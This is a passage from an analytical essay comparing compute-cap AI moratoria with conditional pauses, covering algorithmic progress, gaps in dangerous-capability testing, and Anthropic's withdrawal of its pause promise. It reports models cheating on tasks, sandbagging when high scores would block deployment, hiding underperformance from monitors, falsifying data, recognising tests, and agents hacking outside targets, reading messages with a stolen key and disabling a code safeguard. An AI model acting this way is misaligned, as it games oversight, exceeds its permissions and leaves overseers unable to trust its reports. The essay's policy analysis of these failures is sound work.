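Here *N* is the number of chips, *s* the top speed of each, *u* the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and *t* the time it takes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second under assumptions that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. In a 90-day run, a developer would need about 130 such chips to reach the threshold in MIRI's ban and 1,300 to reach PauseAI's.

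A compute cap also sets a condition, because developers may train until a run reaches a certain size, much as a responsible scaling policy (RSP) lets them train until a model reaches a certain ability. But the cap applies to an input, which a regulator can count in advance.

A compute threshold can also lead to something milder than a ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty in which crossing the threshold triggers oversight, with a pause only if the risk proves unacceptable.

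Because a cap measures inputs, it stops some large models that would have been harmless and lets through some small ones that are dangerous. Scher and colleagues set the cap low, accepting that it will stop more harmless models. They do so because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low. PauseAI admits it cannot be certain that 10²⁵ FLOP is safe. Its third criterion, the MMLU score, would require developers to forecast the score before training, which is the problem a compute cap is supposed to avoid.

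### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

A cap limits actual computation, but a model's abilities more closely follow effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, even if the legal limit stayed the same, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years after the treaty begins could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at the start.

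To keep ability constant, the cap on training compute has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. If the cap starts at *C*₀ and algorithms improve by a factor of *g* each year, it has to be *C*₀/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. If *g* is 3, for example, the cap has to fall by two-thirds every year.

The result is sensitive to *g*, which nobody knows precisely. The next table starts from MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and adds two faster rates as illustrations. The last column shows when a cap that holds ability constant would fall to 10²² FLOP, below which MIRI's draft imposes no oversight.

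| Yearly gain from algorithms | What a fixed cap allows after three years, in first-year FLOP | Yearly cut needed to hold ability constant | Time until the cap has to be 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | to a third | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁷ | to a tenth | 2 years |
| 30-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | to a thirtieth | 1.4 years |

All this assumes that better algorithms help small runs as much as large ones. Some improvements may pay off only at a scale that the treaty forbids, in which case they would weaken the limit less. Researchers might also make fewer discoveries if they couldn't test their ideas in very large runs. But progress can also come in jumps, which might give a regulator very little warning. Ho and his colleagues estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture on which current language models depend, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal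 to nearly two years of average progress. A discovery of the same size would make a run at MIRI's limit equivalent to one of 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the roughly 5 × 10²⁴ used to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

An incomplete cap still slows AI development. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is pausing AI possible* guesses that a strictly enforced threshold would slow it by a factor of two to four. Anthropic's example of ninefold annual growth in effective compute gives the lower end of that range. If computation stays fixed, effective compute still triples each year, so progress that would have taken one year takes two.

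Lowering the initial cap adds further delay, one year for every factor of three if training efficiency triples annually. MIRI's limit is ten times lower than PauseAI's, so it should hold new models below any given level of ability for about 2.1 years longer. But that advantage shrinks while governments negotiate. If the trend has continued since Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025, a training run at their limit would already achieve about as much as one three times larger would have then. They expected this, which is one reason they set the limit so low.

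### Existing models

A developer can also build on an existing model. Post-training can add to the model's abilities with much less computation than it took to make the model, and a limit on new models might not count that earlier computation. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which is 2% of the computation used to make gpt-oss-120B.

That limit would be difficult to enforce. Under the draft, clusters of up to 16 H100s may stay outside monitored facilities, and a cluster of that size could illegally perform 10²³ operations in about 73 days. The limit also applies to each run, so regulators would have to decide whether to treat ten small runs on the same model as one large one. Scher and colleagues chose the size of the unmonitored cluster so that training a forbidden new model would take an impractical two years, but this leaves a much smaller margin against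 upgrading an old one.

Distillation is another shortcut, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a stronger one. The small model's FLOP count does not include the computation used to train the stronger model. Distillation probably does more to spread existing abilities than to create new ones, since the small model mainly learns to imitate. But it could still give many more people a model that the cap was supposed to keep scarce. MIRI's draft partly addresses this. Developers have to disclose their training data for runs above 10²² FLOP, and the approved list covers methods for generating data. Inspectors could therefore forbid distillation in those runs, but they would not see the data for smaller ones.

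Finally, people can get more from a model without training it, by letting it work longer on a problem or by running it many times and keeping the best answer. Tan argues in another forum comment that PauseAI began when developers were making progress mainly through larger training runs, and that more of the gains now come from computation during use. A training cap does not restrict this computation, because the weights do not change. MIRI's approved list also leaves out methods such as prompting for the same reason.

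Scher and colleagues recognise the problem, but thought their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. As of August 2025, they did not think it obvious that using existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement looked less secure by February 2026, when Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. If existing models can do useful AI research, a ban on training also needs controls on how people use them. Scher and colleagues think such controls would be more invasive and perhaps impossible to verify, which is a large part of their case for stopping early.

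### What it costs to close the gaps

The simplest response to improving algorithms is to lower the compute cap. *Urging an international AI treaty*, an open letter, calls for global compute thresholds and a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would endanger security. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the US and China both approved it.

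To decide how far to lower the compute cap, the technical body would test models the cap permits, so a moratorium still depends partly on tests. If testers underestimate what a model trained with 10²³ FLOP can do, the cap stays too high. This mistake should be less dangerous than under an RSP, because the tested models are well below the frontier, but that margin protects people only while someone keeps adjusting the cap.

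As the cap falls, it also applies to more people. If progress is threefold a year, the run that takes two years on 16 unmonitored H100s today would have an equivalent that takes only a week on the same chips 4.2 years from now. To keep the same protection, a government would have to inspect smaller clusters each year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They do not know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be morally wrong to try.

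That is why they want their treaty to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on ways to spread a training run across many small sites. They admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They hope to keep the restrictions narrow and leave work on uses such as drug discovery unrestricted. But a new training method for a medical model may well work for a general one too, so a government body would have to decide repeatedly which research to restrict.

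The number of people affected depends on how broadly the body defines the restrictions. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Governments could interview researchers, track where they work and punish those who break the rules. These measures might be manageable for a few thousand people but would be much more oppressive if applied to a whole academic field. They would be least effective against a small group working on a new kind of AI that needed few chips.

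PauseAI suggests a narrower restriction, on publishing algorithms that make training or running models much more efficient. It compares the enforcement to that of existing bans on illegal pornography. A publication ban would slow the spread of a discovery, but the company that made it could still use it. Plan A instead requires companies to publish their algorithms, which makes a secret lead less likely and makes each improvement available to everyone who has the chips to use it.

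Limits on chips address a different problem. Faster chips do not raise a cap expressed in FLOP, but they make a forbidden run cheaper and easier to hide. PauseAI quotes Nora Belrose's figure that the computing power a given sum buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued for five years, the same money would buy four times as much computation. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, each unit of computation would achieve as much as 243 units do today. Together, these changes would cut the cost of reaching a given ability almost a thousandfold, so a secret project that would cost $100 million today would cost about $100,000.

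PauseAI and MIRI therefore want to restrict AI chips as well. MIRI's draft bans research into more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them, and would allow the US and China to cap yearly production. These limits would hurt people who have no interest in frontier training, because the same chips run existing AI services. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that under Plan A, governments might also have to ration consumer hardware through tradable permits, or require it to use chips that cannot train AI, if production seemed likely to grow to about twice its current level.

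Scher and colleagues considered going further and destroying the existing chips. A country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary industry, so others would have much longer to react. They decided that the extra time did not clearly justify giving up everything people do with the chips now, so their treaty would let the chips keep running under inspection.

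## What happens when tests miss a danger

Unlike a compute cap, a conditional pause takes effect only after a warning, so training continues if none comes. Tests can miss a danger if testers don't bring out enough of a model's abilities, the model recognises the test and behaves differently, or nobody has written a test for that danger. A warning can also come too late if the model has already done harm inside the company or its abilities have jumped since the last round of tests.

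Much of the recent evidence concerns two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR reported on in June 2026, and the stronger GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. This means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

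### Weak elicitation

METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and the measured time horizon depends almost entirely on how one counts those attempts.

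| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given, since the tasks are unreliable at this length |

A policy that ordered a pause at 50 hours would let training continue on the first reading and stop it on the other two. When a model cheats on a task, it is unclear whether it could have done the task honestly, so none of the three methods is clearly right, and METR considered none of the numbers robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be correct, but METR's own measurement was compatible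 with almost any conclusion.

Refusals cause a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 60-question test of the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, with a warning threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63% if refusals count as wrong answers and 90% if they count as right. The threshold lies between the two scores, and OpenAI cautiously used the higher one. Developers can address the problem more directly by testing a version of the model trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did for its harder biology tests. That version scored slightly higher than the ordinary one on some of those tests and lower on another, and stayed below every threshold.

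Testers can also stop too soon. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra worked with up to 64 helper agents to break into a widely used web browser. It took 29 hours to succeed against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to break the official release. A tester who gave up after a day would have recorded a failure. Irregular, an outside security lab, also tested Astra and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Its targets and conditions differed from OpenAI's, so the results don't contradict each other, but Irregular's results alone would have made a weaker case for the Critical level. OpenAI describes test scores as a lower bound on what a model can do.

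### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness matters most in tests of behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its users, because the model may behave well only when its input looks like a test. It matters less in tests of ability, unless the model has an incentive to do badly.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced how this awareness developed in OpenAI's o3 model. The joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, covered a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve o3's abilities and came before any safety training. At different points in that stage, they tested the model's behaviour and read its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. The share of samples in which o3 wrote that it seemed to be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%,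 although the training itself included no such tests. On ability tests, the share stayed at zero.

That zero is good news for the conditional pause, since most of its triggers are tests of ability. But one experiment in the study comes close to the situation that an RSP creates. The testers told o3 that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. As training went on, the model reasoned more and more about being evaluated. There was no such increase when they told it that a score below the threshold would block deployment. When high scores would block deployment, o3 did badly on purpose in 1.7% of samples late in this training stage and in 10.8% by the time OpenAI released it. A company that halts work on any model scoring above a threshold creates the same incentive, and future models could read about it in their training data.

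Nobody can rely on monitoring to catch a model that deliberately does badly on tests. When testers told Astra to do badly and hide it, OpenAI's monitors often failed to detect this. The result is evidence that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when instructed to, not that it tends to do so.

Apollo also tested Astra before its release. It had three days to test a near-final version in six simulated settings. In one of them, a research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra also wrote about being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at its own maximum setting. Apollo concluded that with so much awareness of testing and so little time, the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

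What a model writes about being tested is also weak evidence of whether it can recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. When the institute asked models after a session whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the rate at which they mentioned the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who read only the transcripts would have thought that awareness was declining.

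In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies that keep their weights private did best. Li and colleagues also found that questions that reveal this ability in one model can produce near-random answers from another. Testers who use a fixed set of questions may therefore underestimate how well a model recognizes tests, which is another case of weak elicitation.

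There is some evidence that models can find a realistic test hard to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a simulation that closely copied a real coding tool. On ordinary tasks, even the best model they tested could tell the simulation from real use only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the models could still tell the difference on tasks that offered a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because models rarely get such high-stakes tasks in real use, so the task itself reveals the test. They found no sabotage by any of the four models, but acknowledged that they could miss a model that sabotages only when it is confident it won't be caught.

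It is also unclear how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect in open-weight reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that "evaluation awareness" refers to several different abilities. That would help explain the conflicting results.

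OpenAI's own data suggests that awareness of being tested does not account for all of Astra's good behaviour. The company replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had written about being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. However, that comparison still includes any tasks in which a model recognised the simulation but didn't write about it.

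### Dangers that nobody wrote a test for

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then wrote a test for this kind of behaviour. It gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding systems, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. With the usual product safeguards switched off, Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of attempts at its maximum reasoning setting, while Astra never did. METR had already noted Sol's cheating in June, so the general tendency was known, but OpenAI measured this form of it only after the break-in.

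Contact between agents followed the same pattern. Sol speculated about other agents and how it might reach them in 43% of a sample of its attempts at those hacking problems, compared with less than 4% for Astra. OpenAI based these measurements on what it saw in the Hugging Face incident. It admits that they still don't cover contact between agents working for the same user, which it had noticed in internal testing.

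AISI also wrote a new test for Astra after models had attacked real open-source software projects. In a simulated hacking exercise, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not yet say how much this affected its behaviour. Evaluation awareness can make a test overstate a danger as well as miss one, as this test does if Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation.

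All three tests came after an incident, so they are most useful for preventing a repeat. Adding tests after an incident may be acceptable for a break-in that people can investigate and repair, but it would be a poor way to learn about the catastrophes that RSPs are supposed to prevent. A developer can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of, so a model that passes every test may still be dangerous in other ways.

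### Harm before the test

A model can act during training, and staff often use it long before customers do. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents were evidently running without them. Working without safeguards is hard to avoid entirely, because testers have to remove a model's refusals and other restrictions to see everything it can do. The more of its abilities they draw out, the more dangerous the model is to work with, and they have to do this work before they know the test results.

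OpenAI responded by moving some of its checks earlier. Staff can't use an Astra-class model until it has passed an alignment evaluation, and only some of them can use it at first. The company's automated monitors now cover every session in which Astra uses tools, including training runs. OpenAI paused work that did not meet these rules. The alignment evaluation still comes after most of the training, so the company depends on confinement and monitoring during training.

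The replayed employee tasks suggest what can happen inside a company. In one, a user asked Astra to find the cause of duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read workplace messages without asking for permission. In another, it changed a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code so that it could deploy some. Flags this serious were rare, but at 0.063% of tasks, there would be about 630 in every million.

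METR thinks that pre-release tests cannot show whether this kind of behaviour is declining. If later models seem to misbehave less, they may have become safer or they may have learned to avoid the monitors. METR says that telling these apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems and is "impossible to validate" in the usual kind of evaluation.

### Jumps between tests

Anthropic's original sixfold buffer worked only if abilities grew fairly smoothly with effective compute. The difference between Sol and Astra shows how uneven progress can be.

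| What the test measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how compiled programs function, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Exploiting flaws in software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacking real software and hardware (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
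| Predicting how a change to a protein affects its function | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which variants of a harmless virus will assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 |

Some of Astra's cyber scores rose several-fold while one of its biology scores did not change. A developer that schedules tests by effective compute alone cannot know which ability is about to jump. These figures overstate the change between tests, because they compare released models and OpenAI also tests versions in between. AISI also warned that its maths figure may be inflated because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI did notice this jump before the release, when it realised that Astra might reach the Critical level.

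The next danger could be harder to detect. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit writing even at its lowest reasoning setting, though OpenAI suspects that the score partly reflects memorized answers. No later model can score higher on that test, however much stronger it is. OpenAI has already retired two older cybersecurity tests for this reason.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test misses 20 of them. Of the 900 safe models, 810 pass. That makes 830 passes in all, and 20 of those models are dangerous, or 2.4%. In general, if *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly flags, then

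*P*(dangerous given a pass) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

More tests help a great deal if they fail for unrelated reasons, because a dangerous model then has only a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of passing three of them. If the tests all fail for the same reason, the 20 dangerous models that passed the first also pass the second and third. The table assumes that in this case the tests also share their false alarms.

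| Evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No test | 10% |
| One pass | 2.4% |
| Three passes, all failures independent | 0.1% |
| Three passes, if 5% of dangerous models defeat every test for one shared reason and other failures are independent | 0.8% |
| Three passes, all failures shared | 2.4% |

Even a small shared weakness removes much of the benefit of using several tests. If only one dangerous model in twenty can defeat every test, the remaining risk is nearly seven times as high as it would be with independent tests. Shared weaknesses are quite likely. A model that can detect one test of its behaviour can probably detect similar ones, and outside testers who use the same access and elicitation methods may all miss the same ability and pass the model.

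The risk that remains after a model passes a test also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who thinks 1% of new models are dangerous will put the risk after one pass at 0.2%, while someone who starts at 50% will put it at 18%. They can agree completely about the quality of the test and still disagree about whether training should go on. Different starting estimates are probably behind a large part of the dispute between supporters of RSPs and supporters of a moratorium.

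### Can better triggers solve the problem?

One reply is to set the trigger very low. Suppose testers lower it until the test catches 95 of the 100 dangerous models but also flags 360 of the 900 safe ones. The chance that a passing model is dangerous falls from 2.4% to 0.9%. The number of models stopped rises from 170 to 455, and the share of those that are safe rises from 53% to 79%. A low trigger gives a useful margin against weak elicitation and moderate jumps in ability. But it doesn't help with a danger that no test measures, and a model that does badly on purpose may still score below the trigger.

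OpenAI's treatment of Astra's biology results is a mild version of this policy. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers and classed the model at its High level as a precaution, but acknowledged that later laboratory studies might change the conclusion. Being too cautious places relatively little burden on the company here, because the High level does not stop training. The same caution would be a much greater burden if every flag halted a training run.

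Another reply is to act as soon as developers cannot rule out a danger. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra. Axios reports that it slowed the release to add safety tests after determining that the model could reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It also tightened its internal controls before confirming the level. The suspicion was correct, and waiting for confirmation would have left the model under weaker protection. But OpenAI already tracked cybersecurity risks and had many tests for them, whereas developers cannot suspect a specific danger they haven't thought of.

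How strict this rule is depends on what counts as ruling something out. If a developer has to get the risk below 1%, one pass is not enough in the example above. Three passes are enough if the tests are independent, but not if they fully share a weakness. Somebody therefore has to judge how independent the tests are, which is much harder to measure than a score. Similarly, a regulator that accepted METR's overall judgement of Sol would have let OpenAI continue, while one that required a robust measurement of Sol's time horizon would have stopped it.

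Hubinger's case for RSPs depended on somebody learning to test what a model would try to do. Hubinger hoped for tests that would require a developer to show that it understood its model well enough to know if other tests had missed a problem. If such tests worked, they would help with evaluation awareness and unforeseen dangers, which the other replies barely address. Hubinger did not want to write the requirement down in 2023, because any measure of understanding that people could define then would have been too easy to game.

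Researchers have since made some progress. Li and colleagues cite studies that detect evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity and change its safety-related behaviour by altering that activity. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) look for ways to tell whether a model is acting to get reward. They give the example of a program rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A program that looked for the coin would behave identically in every level with the coin in its usual place, so no number of such tests could tell the two apart.

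None of this yet amounts to a test that could safely decide whether a training run continues. The chain of thought, which developers use most to see how models reason, has also become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. If this continues, OpenAI expects to be much less confident that its present monitors can detect misbehaviour. Better methods may replace those monitors, but a plan that relies on understanding-based tests assumes that these methods will be ready before the models that need them.

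### The same standard for a moratorium

A moratorium blocks models above its limit without needing to test them. If a limit had ruled out both Sol and Astra, it would not have mattered which of METR's readings was right or whether Astra recognised Apollo's tests. This is most valuable against dangers nobody has thought of, which more tests of known dangers would not address. A moratorium also prevents any harm that a forbidden model could cause during training, because it stops the training run from happening.

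Existing models are not treated this way. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a moratorium that began the day after Astra's release would have stopped larger successors but left Astra in use. If ten models in use have each passed one test like the one in the example, and whether one is dangerous doesn't affect the chance that the others are, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.976¹⁰, or about 22%. A moratorium keeps larger models from adding to that risk but does not reduce it.

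Under a cap on training computation, the risk from existing models could still grow. OpenAI warns that fine-tuning, longer runs or new kinds of interaction may bring out abilities that its testers did not see. Better algorithms would also strengthen the smaller models that the cap permits. Some dangers depend little on the size of a training run. The danger from agents that find each other and act together depends on how many copies are running and what they can access, so the cap would not remove it. To address undetected dangers, a government would still need tests, monitors and the power to withdraw a model, which a conditional pause also requires.

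A moratorium could give testers more time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and AISI could not complete its planned tests of how well monitors work when the model acts as an agent. If the strongest models stayed the same for a year or more, testers could try better elicitation on them and write new tests as problems came to light. Evaluation awareness might be harder to overcome, since a model that already recognises one kind of test would recognise more tests of that kind. But a compute cap does not oblige anyone to retest models already in use or withdraw one that fails, so a treaty would have to require both separately.

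## Whether companies keep a promise to pause

Even a perfect test stops a training run only if the developer acts on the result. Pausing is expensive, and developers usually promise to do it years before they might have to. Anthropic is the most instructive case because it was the first company to promise a pause and has since withdrawn the promise.

### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

Anthropic (2023) promised to pause whenever its scaling outran its safeguards. In a footnote, it ruled out the most obvious excuse for not pausing, that other companies' models were dangerous too, because it feared that this reasoning would start a "race to the bottom". It made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe, and only if AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments before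 loosening its rules. It told the British government that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

The second version of the policy, from October 2024, had a much wider exception. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the risk. If it did lower its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that this made all of Anthropic's promises conditional in principle on what its competitors did.

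Few readers noticed the exception, and Anthropic did little to draw attention to it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. By then the company had been discussing a replacement for months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who recalls that in January 2025 staff could read early discussion of something like the third version.

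Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. It explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice leads to a bad result for everyone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". TIME reported that Anthropic was dropping the central pledge of its safety policy, but Kaplan denied that this was a U-turn.

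Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen, so nobody can know whether it would have kept the promise. But it withdrew the promise when keeping it began to look as though it would require a large sacrifice. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

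### What Anthropic still promises

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the two remaining duties to delay, one for when Anthropic has a clear lead and one for when all its competitors are demonstrably careful. Both apply only to models that cross the AI research threshold, so a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon would trigger neither. For such a model, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of misuse, but it only recommends stronger protections to the industry.

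Under another clause, if a competitor has adopted a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

The appendix does not require a delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless or reveals too little to be judged. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. In April 2026 it clarified that it might still pause in such cases, but outsiders would struggle to show that it had failed to "strongly consider" a pause.

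Anthropic must now delay only if it has clear evidence that it is in the lead or strong evidence that its competitors are careful. It expects that it will often lack the information to tell, and in that case it may continue. This reverses the burden of proof in the 2024 policy. Williams and Freund describe a similar reversal for safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did less, but it now starts from a lower level and will raise it if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

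If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies pose the risk anyway, it has to publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. It also has to describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Governments would at least learn from these disclosures that a company considered the industry's risk high, though the disclosures wouldn't reduce that risk directly.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

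Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, denies that a voluntary pause was ever a core goal of RSPs. He and METR mainly wanted companies to work urgently on safeguards and to try out rules that governments might later adopt. METR's 2023 template suggested an exception for developers that had exhausted every other way of reducing the risk from competitors. In some scenarios, these developers could continue scaling if they told their staff, their board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe.

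He thinks the old policy worked well where the goal was achievable. It led Anthropic to make its models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions, than it otherwise would have. But he thinks it worked badly at the higher safety levels, where the requirements were so daunting that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope they wouldn't need the rest soon.

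Karnofsky's most important argument is about what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can't show that a risk is either low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects to be in this position for a long time with later dangers too. A company that paused alone in the grey zone would suffer all the disadvantages of pausing, and others would probably accuse it of raising a false alarm.

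With any conditional pause, a trigger cautious enough to protect people will probably stop training before the evidence can persuade competitors to stop as well. A company that waits for more persuasive evidence may stop too late to protect people.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to support it. They think that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it could have either fallen behind or used the exception. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred that it drop the promise openly, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible warning that could have spurred others to act. A report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable but carries on will not have the same effect. They also worry that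 the 11 other companies with similar policies will now weaken theirs. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

Mowshowitz agrees that withdrawing the promise openly was better than breaking it quietly, but he thinks Anthropic should still face consequences for having made it. He argues that people relied on the promise and that Anthropic benefited from their trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the forum's discussion of Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka does not fault Karnofsky, whom he considers consistent on this point. Thomas concedes that he and many colleagues made the promise sound much firmer than it was, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement".

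Hubinger had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. He now replies that he meant the conditions written in the policy and never claimed that Anthropic could not change them. Habryka answers that the most important condition was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because they could rewrite everything else. He is right about the procedure, since Anthropic still needs only its own board's approval to change the policy and can wait until the day the new version takes effect to publish it.

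Habryka nevertheless calls the old policy unworkable, and thinks it would have been a mistake for Anthropic to pause just because of it. The two sides disagree less about the decision in February than about what Anthropic's next promise is worth. A promise that a company can rewrite may still influence it, because backing out is embarrassing, and Karnofsky says the original idea relied only on that. But a competitor deciding whether to stop training needs more assurance than another company's wish to avoid embarrassment. Mowshowitz now expects Anthropic to go ahead almost regardless of risk, and has promised to admit he was wrong if it pauses for an extended period at significant cost. The pauses later in 2026 partly test that prediction.

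### Similar exceptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

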